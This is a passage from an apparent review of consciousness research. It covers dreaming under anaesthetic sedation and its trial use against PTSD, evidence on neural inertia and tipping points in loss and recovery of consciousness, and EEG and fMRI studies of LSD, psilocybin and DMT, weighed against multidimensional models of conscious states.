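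However, ten of the 39 men could not be woken in the first round, and they had more of the drug in their blood than those who woke. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about deeper states. The men might also have dreamed in the few seconds it took to wake them, just as people who faint might have their dreamlets while coming round.

This method cannot show what people experience under full surgical anaesthesia, because the anaesthetist must let the drug wear off before the patient can wake. The Liège volunteers were more deeply unresponsive than Valli's, and those given propofol reported nothing. That would fit the idea that dreaming stops under deeper anaesthesia, but they reported only after recovering, so they may have dreamed and forgotten it.

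Evidence from surgery mostly suggests that patients dream near the end of the anaesthetic. Many of the patients in Oman who dreamed said they did so just before waking, and some said the anaesthetist had tried to wake them in the middle of the dream. Leslie and colleagues (2009) found that patients who reported dreams had more fast EEG activity, at around 30 Hz, in the last minutes before they woke. But in four of the 11 studies that compared dreaming with EEG monitor readings during anaesthesia, patients whose readings indicated deeper anaesthesia reported more dreams. The other seven found no clear relationship.

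People can evidently dream under sedation before the drug starts to wear off, unless waking itself produces the dream. But many dreams reported after surgery probably occur as the drug wears off. No one has yet shown that patients dream under propofol anaesthesia deep enough for surgery.

### Dreaming as a treatment

The Stanford team deliberately prolongs the period before waking, partly because a few patients' psychological symptoms improved after they dreamed. Bai (2024), in *Could anesthesia-induced dreams wipe away trauma?*, describes Mare Lucas, who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and nightmares after her son died by suicide. During breast surgery in 2022, she dreamed of her sons' births. Her anaesthetist, Harrison Chow, asked whether she was having happy dreams, then sedated her more deeply while the surgeons finished. She dreamed again, of her son playing with the family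 dog. Her nightmares stopped, and a month later she no longer met the criteria for PTSD. Another bereaved mother recovered in a similar way. Doctors assessed only in retrospect how ill both women had been before surgery.

In September 2026 the team was close to finishing a trial in 15 people with PTSD, according to Stanford's *Anesthesia dreams show promise for treating PTSD* (2026). All of them receive propofol without surgery. Just before the anaesthetic, a therapist helps them imagine a nightmare or another part of the trauma with a better ending. Boris Heifets, who leads the work, calls the early results promising. But every participant receives both the therapy and the dreaming protocol, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

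Heifets argues that these dreams help explain how psychedelic therapy works. Propofol is not a psychedelic, yet he reports that people score about as high on a questionnaire about mystical experience after these dreams as after a fairly strong dose of psilocybin. If they also recover in a similar way, the experience may matter more than the drug. But in an earlier study, his team gave people with depression either ketamine or a placebo during anaesthesia, and both groups improved although neither had a psychedelic experience. Heifets attributes this at least partly to the attention and care they received, which could also have helped the patients with PTSD.

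A randomised trial listed on ClinicalTrials.gov may help show whether dreaming under sedation improves outcomes. It aims to enrol 42 participants and compares deep sedation intended to produce dreams with light sedation in which people stay responsive. However, deep sedation requires more propofol, so a better result in that group could come from the drug rather than the dreams.

Propofol's own effect on PTSD is uncertain. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that most studies link the drug to more PTSD, including studies of people who received it soon after a road accident or during emergency surgery. Patients who needed propofol may have been more badly injured, and these results may not apply to people treated years after a trauma. A randomised trial in intensive care found no difference in PTSD between sedated and unsedated patients, but the sedated patients also received midazolam.

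Dreams under sedation are not always pleasant. Of the Stanford surgical patients who dreamed, 86% described their dreams as positive. In Valli and colleagues' experiment, 13 of the 33 reports with dream-like scenes included positive feelings and 11 included negative ones. The drugs, the questions and the patients' expectations could all have contributed to the difference.

### How sensation is blocked while dreaming continues

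Some anaesthetics might disconnect people from the world by reducing activity in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from most of the senses to the cortex. In the four-drug study that included S-ketamine, unresponsive volunteers given propofol, dexmedetomidine or sevoflurane had lower activity in the thalamus than responsive volunteers with similar amounts of drug in their blood. This was not true of S-ketamine, so something else would have to explain disconnection under ketamine.

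The researchers counted every unresponsive volunteer as disconnected, although only 4 of the 11 people interviewed after propofol, and 5 of the 11 after sevoflurane, reported an experience. The lower activity in this comparison could therefore reflect a loss of experience in some volunteers as well as a loss of contact with the surroundings.

Casey and colleagues tested the brain's response to sounds more directly. They played repeated tones to volunteers on dexmedetomidine, occasionally changed the tone, and recorded the EEG. New and repeated tones produced different responses when the volunteers were aware of their surroundings. During dreaming, tones still produced responses, but this difference disappeared because repeated tones now produced a wave that had previously followed only new ones, and the response to new tones weakened. Sikka and colleagues interpret this as a failure of prediction.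 Normally the brain learns to expect a repeated sound and responds less to it, but in the dreaming volunteers every sound seemed to be about equally surprising.

Another experiment, reported in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* (2018), bypassed the senses by stimulating the parietal cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring the EEG response. In people who reported dreams after sleep or ketamine, the response contained less alpha activity than when they were awake. Because the pulse acts on the cortex directly, signals stopping at the ears or the thalamus cannot easily explain the change. The cortex itself was responding differently, which might be why people can keep dreaming under ketamine while the thalamus remains active.

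## Is consciousness lost and regained suddenly or by degrees?

A volunteer on a slowly rising dose of propofol may squeeze a hand at one command and fail to at the next. The behaviour changes suddenly, and brain activity might change just as suddenly, or it might have been changing for several minutes. The volunteer's experience is a separate question, because it could fade gradually until they no longer hear a command well enough to obey it.

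### How people stop responding

In *Electroencephalogram signatures of loss and recovery of consciousness from propofol* (2013), Purdon, Ching and colleagues gradually raised and then lowered the dose of propofol while asking people to respond to a word or a click every four seconds. As the dose rose, people stopped responding to the clicks while they still responded to the words. As it fell, they responded to the words again before the clicks. So at some doses, whether a person counted as responsive depended on which sound the researchers played.

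According to the Fields Institute's *Electroencephalogram Signatures of Loss and Recovery of Consciousness During Propofol-Induced General Anesthesia*, a summary of a talk on this work, the probability of a response fell gradually. Someone who responds to half the words might hear every word dimly, or might be fully alert for some words and unconscious for others. Averages across people are even less informative, because if ten people each stop responding abruptly but at different doses, the average still falls gradually.

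An abrupt change can mislead too, because researchers often raise the dose in steps. In a similar experiment, *Broadband slow-wave modulation in posterior and anterior cortex tracks distinct states*, ten volunteers received propofol in doses meant to produce brain levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 micrograms per millilitre, with 14 minutes at each level. A person who stops responding just after a step up may be reacting to the sudden rise in the drug.

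### Sudden and gradual changes in the brain

In Purdon and colleagues' study, very slow EEG waves, below 1 Hz, grew stronger as people lost responses. Alpha waves stopped being coordinated at the back of the head, and coordinated alpha waves appeared at the front. These changes happened at about the same time and reversed as people recovered. But the typical frequency of the EEG at the front of the head followed the probability of responding, so it changed by degrees.

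Electrodes inside the skull show a sharper change. *Rapid fragmentation of neuronal networks at the onset of propofol-induced unconsciousness* reports that a slow oscillation began abruptly in the cortex and people became unresponsive within seconds. Kordas explains that neurons could still fire afterwards, but only during part of each slow wave, and activity in different areas of the cortex was no longer synchronised. He also describes two macaques trained to hold down a button for a drink. Coordinated activity between an area for touch and an area for planning movement broke down before the monkeys stopped doing the task.

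Other changes come after a person stops responding. Ní Mhuircheartaigh and colleagues (2013) gave 16 people propofol and kept raising the dose past that point. Each person's slow waves grew to a ceiling and stayed there as the dose rose further. The researchers also scanned 12 of them while playing sounds and applying other stimuli. As the slow waves approached their ceiling, the thalamus and cortex stopped reacting normally to the stimuli, although they still exchanged signals with each other. The researchers suggest that the ceiling marks the end of perception. If so, people may still perceive something for a while after they stop responding. But a brain can react to a sound that the person does not experience, so the scans cannot establish when perception ended.

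Even below that ceiling, slow waves vary by degrees. Each wave has an active period, when neurons fire, and a silent period, when they don't. *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in rats in which deeper anaesthesia made the silent periods longer and the waves less frequent. Across such experiments, the frequency ranges from about one wave every four seconds to four waves a second.

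At very high doses of anaesthetic, the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and almost flat stretches. Doctors have generally assumed that this pattern, called burst suppression, marks a deeper state from which it is harder to recover. *Duration of EEG suppression does not predict recovery time* tested this in 27 healthy people after three hours of isoflurane. The time they had spent in suppression did not predict how soon they recovered or how impaired their thinking was afterwards. A scale that ranks people by EEG suppression may therefore be a poor measure of how far they are from waking.

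### What returns first

Researchers studying which parts of the brain become active on waking from anaesthesia have to separate the effect of waking from the effect of the drug wearing off. Långsjö, Alkire and colleagues (2012), in *Returning from Oblivion*, designed an experiment to separate the two, using propofol, dexmedetomidine and a scanner that measures blood flow. When volunteers first responded to a spoken command, regions deep in the brain that control arousal and emotion became active and linked up with parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, though only limited areas of the cortex were involved.

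Långsjö and colleagues describe this network as the minimum needed for a conscious state. But their sign of consciousness was movement on command, so the network may include areas that people need for understanding or moving rather than for experience. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* compared responsive and unresponsive volunteers during constant dosing, and calls activity in the thalamus, the cingulate cortex and the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe, "fundamental for human consciousness". Most of the unresponsive volunteers later described experiences, however, so lower activity in these regions is better evidence of disconnection from the surroundings than of unconsciousness.

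Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021), in *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, followed people for much longer. They gave 30 healthy volunteers propofol for 15 minutes and then isoflurane for three hours, at a dose high enough for surgery. After they stopped the gas, a recording told the volunteers every 30 seconds to squeeze a hand. Each volunteer began six computer tests after obeying two sets of commands in a row, and repeated the tests every half hour for three hours. Another 30 people, who stayed awake reading or watching television, took the same tests so that the researchers could correct for improvement from practice.

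The complexity of the volunteers' EEG was already back to normal in the two minutes before they responded. Yet their thinking was at its worst just after they responded, when their speed on five of the six tests was more than five standard deviations below normal. EEG complexity alone would have suggested that they had recovered, even though their test results indicated that recovery had barely begun.

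Executive function, which includes reasoning and flexible thinking, was among the abilities least affected and soon approached its earlier level, although Mashour and colleagues had expected it to return last. They measured it by asking volunteers to sort objects by rules that the volunteers had to work out. Accuracy on this test very probably returned more than half an hour before accuracy on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. The order in which the other abilities returned is less clear. In one set of results, accuracy on a test of sustained attention returned early, but in another it mostly failed to recover. After three hours, the volunteers were about as accurate as the people who had stayed awake, though still slightly slower on four tests.

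The order also depends on the tests. A person may do well on one because it tolerates slowness or brief lapses, rather than because the brain areas it relies on recovered sooner. Each round took 15 to 25 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about the first few minutes after waking. People coming round from G-LOC were also confused at first, but only for seconds.

Mashour and colleagues connect the early return of reasoning to global neuronal workspace theory. In this theory, information becomes conscious when a network including the frontal and parietal cortex makes it available to many other processes, such as memory and speech. They suggest that the network was at least partly working again when the volunteers woke. But they found no significant link between the complexity of the volunteers' frontal EEG and their reasoning afterwards.

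Långsjö and colleagues had found much less activity in this part of the brain. Mashour and colleagues attribute the difference to the drug. Volunteers in the earlier experiment woke with a sedative still in their blood, whereas volunteers in the later one had cleared almost all the isoflurane by the time they responded. The later experiment also used EEG, which records little from the deep regions that the scanner in the earlier one picked out.

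### Why people wake at a lower dose

Anaesthetists who use computer-controlled pumps often notice that a patient loses consciousness at one estimated level of a drug in the brain and wakes at a lower one, according to *Neural inertia and differences between loss of and recovery from consciousness*. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its earlier states as well as on present conditions.

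Some of the difference could arise because drugs take time to pass from the blood into the brain. Suppose a person stops responding whenever the brain contains more than 2.0 micrograms of propofol per millilitre and responds whenever it contains less. An anaesthetist raises the blood level by 0.1 every minute, and the brain level follows five minutes behind. When the brain reaches 2.0, the blood is at 2.5. When the anaesthetist later lowers the blood level at the same rate, the blood is down to 1.5 by the time the brain falls to 2.0. Judged by blood samples, the person would appear to lose responsiveness at 2.5 and regain it at 1.5, although the threshold in the brain was 2.0 both times.

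Alternatively, the drug might reach the brain at once, and the brain might really have two thresholds.

| | Blood level | Brain level if there is only a lag | Brain level if there are two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stops responding | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Person responds again | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The anaesthetist could tell a lag from two thresholds by holding the blood level at 1.8 until the brain caught up. If there is only a lag, the person will respond whether the dose has been rising or falling. If there are two thresholds, the person will stay awake or anaesthetised, depending on which they were before.

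In *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness* (2010), Friedman, Sun and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in mice and fruit flies. They counted a mouse as anaesthetised when it could no longer turn itself upright, and a fly when it had not moved for five minutes. The table gives the gas concentration at which the responses of half the animals had changed.

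| Animal and gas | Loss | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, halothane | 0.77% | 0.27% |
| Mice, isoflurane | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| Flies, halothane | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Flies, isoflurane | 0.43% | 0.29% |

The researchers then measured the amount of each gas in the mice's brains and found significantly less at the point of return than at the point of loss, so a delay in the gas reaching the brain could not explain the whole gap. Friedman and colleagues call the brain's tendency to resist a change of state *neural inertia*. They compare it to agar, a jelly that melts at 85°C but does not set again until it cools to 40°C. At 60°C it may be liquid or solid, depending on which it was before.

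Genes can also alter the gap. Mice that cannot make noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, lost the ability to right themselves at 0.77% isoflurane and did not regain it until the concentration fell to 0.37%. In their normal siblings, the figures were 0.87% and 0.75%. When the researchers restored noradrenaline only in the brain, the gap shrank to normal, which is strong evidence that the brain itself contributes to it. In flies with a mutation that makes them sleep less, the gap almost disappeared.

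Luppi, Spindler and colleagues (2021), in *The Inert Brain*, suggest a more familiar cause. People are often groggy for 20 minutes or more after waking, and the effect is worst after deep sleep. If some anaesthetics produce a form of artificial sleep, a person coming round from them would be similarly groggy. Sleepy animals need less anaesthetic to lose consciousness, so a sleepy brain would also need less to stay unconscious.

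This fits the finding that sleep-deprived animals show more neural inertia, though anything that weakens wakefulness might have the same effect. Luppi and colleagues propose a more direct test, anaesthetising people who have just woken from deep sleep to see whether they need a lower dose than usual. The researchers expect little inertia with ketamine, because its effects do not resemble sleep.

### Tests in people

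Researchers can't sample a healthy volunteer's brain to see how much anaesthetic it contains, so they measure the drug in the blood or breath and use a formula to estimate the level in the brain. Their results therefore depend on how quickly they assume the drug moves into and out of the brain.

Kuizenga, Colin and colleagues (2018), in *Test of neural inertia in humans during general anaesthesia*, anaesthetised 36 volunteers on four occasions, using propofol or sevoflurane, each with and without the opioid remifentanil. They raised the dose in steps and then lowered it. According to Luppi and colleagues' review, Kuizenga's team found no evidence of inertia with propofol but did find it with sevoflurane combined with remifentanil. The result also depended on whether they looked at responses or at features of the EEG.

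*Evidence of hysteresis in propofol pharmacodynamics* (2018) reports that people stopped responding at a higher estimated level of propofol than the one at which they started responding again. But each dosing step lasted only seven minutes, which may have been too short for the level in the brain to match the level in the blood. The paper acknowledges that an error in the formula used to estimate the levels could have produced the difference.

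In *Investigation of Slow-wave Activity Saturation during Surgical Anesthesia*, Warnaby, Sleigh and colleagues analysed 393 EEG recordings. In some people, slow waves persisted as the anaesthetic fell to a very low level, which the researchers consider a sign of neural inertia. In about a third of people, the slow waves then dropped abruptly just as the person began to respond. These people tended to be older and were more likely to be briefly confused after waking. So by this measure, the return of consciousness looks sudden in some people but not in others.

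Critics replied that a different assumption about how fast the drug reaches the brain would remove the gap between the drug levels at which consciousness is lost and returns. Luppi and colleagues cite later modelling work showing that the dispute cannot be settled while researchers have to estimate the drug's level in the brain. Two formulas can both fit the data even though one removes a gap that the brain really produces and the other keeps it. The animal evidence makes some neural inertia in humans likely, but its size is unknown.

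### Systems with two stable states

A system with two stable states can change suddenly even when the force acting on it changes slowly. It behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for being awake and one for being anaesthetised. Raising the dose makes the waking valley shallower. The ball moves a little but stays in that valley until it disappears, then rolls into the other one. Lowering the dose slightly brings the waking valley back, but the ball stays in the anaesthetised valley until that one disappears. In this model, consciousness is lost at a higher dose than the one at which it returns, even if there is no lag between the dose and its effect.

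A simple equation shows the same behaviour:

rate of change of x = x − x³ − 0.77(d − 2)

In this equation, x is how aroused the brain is, with positive values for waking and negative values for anaesthesia, and d is the drug level in the brain. The system settles where the right-hand side is zero. At a drug level of 2, it can settle at x = 1 or x = −1. As the drug level rises to 2.5, the waking state falls gradually from 1 to about 0.58. Just above 2.5, the waking state no longer exists, and x drops to about −1.15. x returns to the waking state only if the drug level falls below 1.5. Because the equation produces both gradual and sudden changes, a brain measure that changes gradually as the dose rises does not rule out a sudden switch.

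Real brains are also noisy, and random fluctuations sometimes push the ball over the hill between the valleys. *Genetic and Anatomical Basis of the Barrier Separating Wakefulness and Anesthetic-Induced Unresponsiveness* points out that hysteresis is useful because it stops small fluctuations from switching the brain between states. Without it, a person might repeatedly fall asleep and wake up.

This suggests a way to test for inertia at a constant dose, so that the result does not depend on how fast the drug moves. Wasilczuk, Harrison and colleagues, in *Resistance to state transitions in responsiveness*, describe two animals with the same overall chance of righting themselves. One switches at random between responding and not responding, on average every other trial. The other tends to stay in the state it was in on the previous trial. Only the second shows inertia, but counting responses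 would not distinguish them. Proekt argues in *Origins of Anesthetic Hysteresis* that this tendency is enough to produce a gap between loss and return.

*Electroencephalographic Evidence for Individual Neural Inertia in Mice That Decreases With Time* reports that neural inertia weakens in individual mice over time. A noisy system with two valleys would behave similarly, because a longer experiment gives the ball more chances to cross the hill. But a drug still spreading slowly through the brain might also produce a gap that shrinks with time.

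Stimulating the brain can also wake an anaesthetised animal without any change in the dose. Mashour and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated part of the prefrontal cortex in animals with a drug that mimics the signalling chemical acetylcholine. The animals woke while still breathing enough sevoflurane to normally keep them anaesthetised.

The best recent evidence for a tipping point in people comes from ordinary sleep. Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, analysed EEG recordings from 1,011 people with an average age of 69. They calculated at least 47 features of the EEG every few seconds, including the strength of different waves and how predictable the signal was. They combined these into a single measure of the distance between the brain's current activity and its activity just after the person fell asleep.

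On average, this distance stayed fairly steady until about ten minutes before sleep, then dropped sharply. A model with two stable states fitted the average curve very closely, with the tipping point four and a half minutes before sleep. In the minutes before the tipping point, the signal fluctuated more and took longer to settle after each fluctuation. Many systems do this as they approach a tipping point, because their current state becomes less stable and they return to it more slowly after a disturbance.

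The researchers recorded a second group of 36 people for about a week each. The model, fitted to one night, could predict the tipping point on other nights with an average error of under a minute. Individual predictions varied by about two minutes.

The model fit individuals less closely than it fit the average. Among the 603 people in the first group who fell asleep steadily and whose data the model could fit, it explained 69% of the variation on average. Li and colleagues did not compare their model with others, so one with a steep but continuous change might fit equally well. They also studied only people falling asleep, and would need to follow them back to waking to show two separate thresholds. In 71% of the individual fits, the tipping point came while the person was still awake by standard scoring, so reaching it does not mean that experience has stopped.

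Sleep is a reasonable guide to propofol and dexmedetomidine, which act partly on the brain's sleep circuits. In these circuits, one group of neurons promotes waking and another promotes sleep, and each inhibits the other. When one group becomes more active, it suppresses the other and so receives less inhibition itself, which makes intermediate states unstable. But these circuits control arousal, which is distinct from experience, since people can dream while asleep. Experience could therefore fade or return gradually even if arousal changes suddenly.

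### Can someone be partly conscious?

The question could be about whether consciousness comes in degrees, so that a drowsy person is less conscious than an alert one. It could also be about whether there are borderline cases, in which there is no definite answer to whether a person is having any experience. Consciousness could come in degrees without having borderline cases, just as a rod is either straight or bent but some bent rods are more bent than others.

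The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen reject the idea that consciousness comes in degrees in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). They argue that a sighted person may be conscious of more things than a blind person, but is not more conscious. On this view, a sedated patient may notice less, think more slowly and forget sooner, but still either has a point of view or does not. Bonhomme and colleagues cite the paper when they recommend that anaesthetists stop speaking of how deeply a drug has removed consciousness and instead ask which elements of consciousness are present.

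The philosopher Andrew Lee replies in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) that the main objections to degrees fail. He argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, and that most theories imply that it does. For example, integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity that a brain can have more or less of. If workspace theory is right, the volunteers who woke with a partly working network might have been less conscious than they were three hours later. Bayne and his co-authors could answer that those volunteers were fully conscious but slow. The volunteers' test scores fit both descriptions, because the two sides disagree about what should count as being more conscious.

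Many people find borderline cases of consciousness hard to accept because they cannot imagine one, since even the faintest experience is still an experience. In *Borderline Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds that this is an unfair test, because trying to imagine what a borderline state feels like already means imagining a clear case of feeling something. He thinks borderline cases are likely because brains change gradually, and no single step seems large enough to turn experience on.

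Evidence for a tipping point weakens this argument somewhat, because a brain that jumps between two states spends little time in between. But the drop that Li and colleagues recorded took several minutes, and even a one-second change involves many neurons that do not all switch together. Borderline cases might therefore still occur, though briefly.

An abrupt end to responses doesn't show that a person lost consciousness abruptly, or that they lost it at all. Researchers score a squeeze on command as present or absent, so a person whose hearing, understanding and will to move all fade gradually will still stop responding at one particular command. There may also be a real and sudden change that affects only the person's awareness of their surroundings. Someone could pass in a moment from hearing the anaesthetist to dreaming of a beach, and would stop squeezing while still conscious.

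## Are psychedelic states higher states of consciousness or only different ones?

Arguments about degrees of consciousness usually concern people who might be less conscious than normal, such as sedated patients, but psychedelics raise the question of whether someone can be more conscious than normal. People on LSD or psilocybin often describe vivid sensations, strong emotions and a feeling of insight, and many writers, including some academics, have called this a higher state than ordinary wakefulness. Bayne and Carter (2018) reject that description in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, largely because the drugs enhance some aspects of consciousness and impair others.

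### The serotonin 2A receptor

LSD acts on several serotonin receptors and on dopamine receptors, so its effects could in principle come from any of them. To find out which receptor matters, researchers give people ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. In *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, 24 healthy people took 100 micrograms of LSD once with ketanserin and once with a placebo. Ketanserin fully blocked both the experience and the changes in brain connectivity.

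Ketanserin also works after the experience has begun. In a trial reported in *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD* (Becker, Klaiber and colleagues, 2022), people took the blocker an hour after LSD. The effects then lasted about 3.5 hours instead of 8.5, according to the review *Trip killers*, although ketanserin did not change how the body processed the LSD. The experience therefore seems to need continuing activity at the receptor.

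Ketanserin also prevents the effects of psilocybin. *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline in a double-blind placebo-controlled study* reports that it greatly reduced the effects of a large dose of mescaline (800 milligrams). The drugs also feel much alike at matched doses. In *Comparative acute effects of mescaline, lysergic acid diethylamide, and psilocybin*, people gave similar ratings to 500 milligrams of mescaline, 100 micrograms of LSD and 20 milligrams of psilocybin. The clearest difference was in duration, with mescaline's effects lasting longest.

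The blocking experiments show that people need an active 2A receptor to have these experiences, but not why activating it causes them. In the interview *The Dimensions of Consciousness* (Carter and Preller, 2020), the psychologist Olivia Carter says researchers still do not understand why people typically hallucinate when this receptor is active but not when any of more than 200 others are.

### What the drugs change

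The effects on vision depend on the dose. Fortier-Davy and Millière's *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states* gives a rough guide for LSD. Between 25 and 75 micrograms, the world seems strange but looks undistorted. Between 75 and 150, real objects appear to change shape. Above 150, people may see things that are not there. Vision can become more vivid without becoming more accurate. Carter and her colleagues found in 2004 that psilocybin impaired high-level motion perception, such as judging the overall direction of many moving dots, but not low-level motion perception.

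People on psychedelics may experience stronger emotions, a changed sense of time, ego dissolution and a feeling that their body has changed. *Back from the rabbit hole* describes impaired thinking alongside increased creativity, and Bayne and Carter's review found poorer attention, memory, decision-making and abstract thought.

Ordinary objects and events can also seem full of meaning, and people may feel, as William James did on nitrous oxide, that they have understood something important.

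### Scoring an altered state

Researchers usually measure these effects with questionnaires. The simplest is a visual analogue scale, a line on which people mark how strongly they felt one effect, such as "intensity". The Altered States of Consciousness questionnaire uses many such lines, each asking how far an experience differed from normal waking. One common version produces 11 scores:

- **Unity and mood:** experience of unity, spiritual experience, bliss, insight and anxiety.
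- **Body and control:** disembodiment, and impaired control and thinking.
- **Perception:** simple images, complex images, sounds that affect what people see, and changed meaning of what they perceive.

*Psychedelics and Consciousness* (Yaden, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) discusses the 30-item Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which covers a narrower range. Its four parts are mystical feelings (such as unity and sacredness), positive mood, a sense of being beyond time and space, and difficulty putting the experience into words.

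Among 16 volunteers who took 100 to 800 milligrams of mescaline, scores on both questionnaires rose with the dose and showed no sign of levelling off. Expectations can also affect scores.

A high score on the altered-states questionnaire means that someone's experience differed greatly from normal, not that they were more conscious, because anxiety and impaired thinking raise the total just as bliss and vivid images do. Such questionnaires also record what people felt they could do but don't test it, so someone can score high for insight and fail a reasoning test. Nor can anyone check whether two people who mark the same point on a rating scale felt the effect equally strongly, which makes it difficult to compare people.

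### Twenty minutes on DMT

Most psychedelics change experience slowly over hours. DMT injected into a vein can take people from ordinary waking to what feels like another world, and back, in about 20 minutes. In *Neural correlates of the DMT experience assessed with multivariate EEG*, Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2019) used this short duration to track changes in experience and brain activity together. They studied 13 volunteers who had taken a psychedelic before. Each received a placebo on the first visit and DMT a week later, at one of four doses from 7 to 20 milligrams. The volunteers lay with their eyes closed under eye shades.

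The researchers collected three kinds of report:

1. Every minute for 20 minutes, the volunteers rated the intensity of the experience aloud.
2. About half an hour after the injection, they rated particular effects on visual analogue scales.
3. The next day, an independent researcher took them through the experience in detail, using their ratings as reminders. The researcher then scored the visual, bodily and emotional effects for each minute.

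The experience peaked two to three minutes after the injection and stayed more intense than on placebo for 17 minutes. Alpha waves weakened sharply, beta waves weakened less, and the EEG became more varied. The strongest rhythm slowed from about 9.3 Hz on placebo to 7.4 Hz, in the theta range.

Delta and theta activity weakened in the first minute but recovered as the experience peaked. When the researchers separated regular rhythms from the irregular background activity in the EEG, they found that the regular delta and theta rhythms were stronger in minutes when people's visions were more intense. Timmermann and colleagues compare this to REM sleep and suggest that the brain switches from processing information from outside to generating a world of its own.

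*DMT alters cortical travelling waves* describes a related change in 13 people. Waves of activity travelling from the front of the brain towards the back weakened, while waves travelling forwards from the visual areas strengthened. The same pattern appears when people look at something, although these volunteers had their eyes closed.

Many of the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the amount of DMT in the blood, the intensity of the experience and the fall in alpha waves all changed over the same few minutes. Almost any effect of DMT on the brain would therefore correlate with the intensity ratings, whether or not it helped to produce the experience. The slow rhythms are more interesting because they tracked the visions but did not significantly track the amount of DMT in the blood. However, the researchers took only a few blood samples during those 20 minutes, so they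 could have missed a link.

The volunteers were also less cut off from their surroundings than their descriptions suggest. To rate the intensity each minute, they had to hear the request, understand it and judge their own state, so their consciousness was at least partly connected, unlike that of a sedated person who dreams and does not respond. The researchers did not test how much else the volunteers noticed.

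Timmermann, Roseman and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain effects of DMT assessed via EEG-fMRI*, combined EEG with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Twenty volunteers received 20 milligrams of DMT and a placebo two weeks apart, and half of them received DMT first. The minute-by-minute ratings came from a second scanning session on the same day, so the researchers compared brain activity in one session with ratings from another.

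The cortex contains networks of regions whose activity normally rises and falls together. On DMT, activity became less coordinated within five of the seven networks studied, while communication between networks increased. The increase was greatest in association cortex, which combines information from the senses and supports language and abstract thought. These areas also have many 2A receptors. Alpha waves weakened and the EEG became more varied, as in the first study.

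Delta waves also increased, though the volunteers were awake, which is further evidence that slow waves alone are a poor sign of unconsciousness.

Timmermann and colleagues conclude that human-specific mental abilities may depend on association cortex working normally, but that wakeful experience may not. The claim about wakeful experience goes further than the evidence, because DMT changed how association cortex communicated but did not switch it off. The study therefore cannot show whether people would have any experience without association cortex.

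Head movement is another concern, because it can create false connections in fMRI and people moved more on DMT. The researchers excluded four volunteers from the main fMRI analysis for moving too much, and found similar results in smaller groups whose movement did not differ between DMT and placebo. They found few links between brain activity and specific effects such as visual images. *Dynamic medial parietal and hippocampal deactivations under DMT relate to sympathetic output*, a later analysis of 14 people, did find such links. Activity fell in the hippocampus and the inner part of the parietal cortex just after the injection, and the size of the fall was related to changes in people's sense of time, space and self.

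### A single scale

The traditional medical view ranks states of consciousness from coma and deep anaesthesia at the bottom to full wakefulness at the top. One version separates wakefulness from awareness, though the two mostly rise and fall together. *The effects of psilocybin and MDMA on between-network resting state functional connectivity* notes that psychedelics fit this model badly. People on them are fully awake, and their awareness is different, but calling it reduced would be misleading.

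*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses* reports that signal diversity rose above the level of restful waking on ketamine, LSD and psilocybin. The same measure is low under propofol and high in waking and REM sleep. The paper takes this as evidence that a practical scale of consciousness can extend above the normal state as well as below it.

The result shows that signal diversity can exceed its normal waking value, but consciousness might not rise with it. Researchers can test the lower part of a consciousness scale based on signal diversity by comparing waking people with deeply anaesthetised people. They have no equivalent test for the upper part, because nobody has identified a person who is more conscious than normal by some other standard.

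### Several dimensions

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen deny that consciousness comes in degrees. In 2016 they proposed that states of consciousness differ in more than one respect. States may differ in what a person can experience and in how far the person can use that experience to think and act. One state could therefore be higher than another on one dimension and lower on a second.

Bayne and Carter apply this approach to psychedelics. They group the laboratory findings on LSD and psilocybin into sensory perception, cognitive function and experiences of unity. Some aspects of perception improve and much of cognition gets worse, so they conclude that the drugs do not produce a higher state. Carter says in the interview that some readers were angry because they thought this meant a lower state, when she had meant that neither "higher" nor "lower" applies.

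The table combines the 2016 and 2018 proposals and applies them to three cases. The scores are rough judgements, with ordinary waking as 0. They assume that the person who faints sees a realistic scene and that the person on ketamine dreams.

| Dimension | Faint | Ketamine anaesthesia | LSD, 100 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness and range of perception | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Attention, memory and reasoning | −2 | −1 | −1 |
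| Use of experience to guide speech and action | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Unity, time, space and self | Often altered | Strongly altered | Altered |

The last row has no numbers because it is unclear which direction would count as higher. Feeling at one with the world is a change, but calling it an improvement requires a further argument.

Some of these states can still be ranked by their scores. The faint ranks below ordinary waking because it is lower on two of the numbered dimensions and higher on none. LSD ranks above ketamine anaesthesia because it scores the same on two dimensions and higher on the third. But neither LSD nor ketamine can be clearly ranked against ordinary waking, since each is higher on perception and lower on the other two dimensions. A faint in which the person experiences nothing cannot be placed in the table, because the dimensions describe ways of being conscious.

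### Can the dimensions be added up?

Defenders of levels can reply that having several dimensions does not rule out an overall score. Fazekas and Overgaard (2016) defended multidimensional models of levels, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen answered them in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016).

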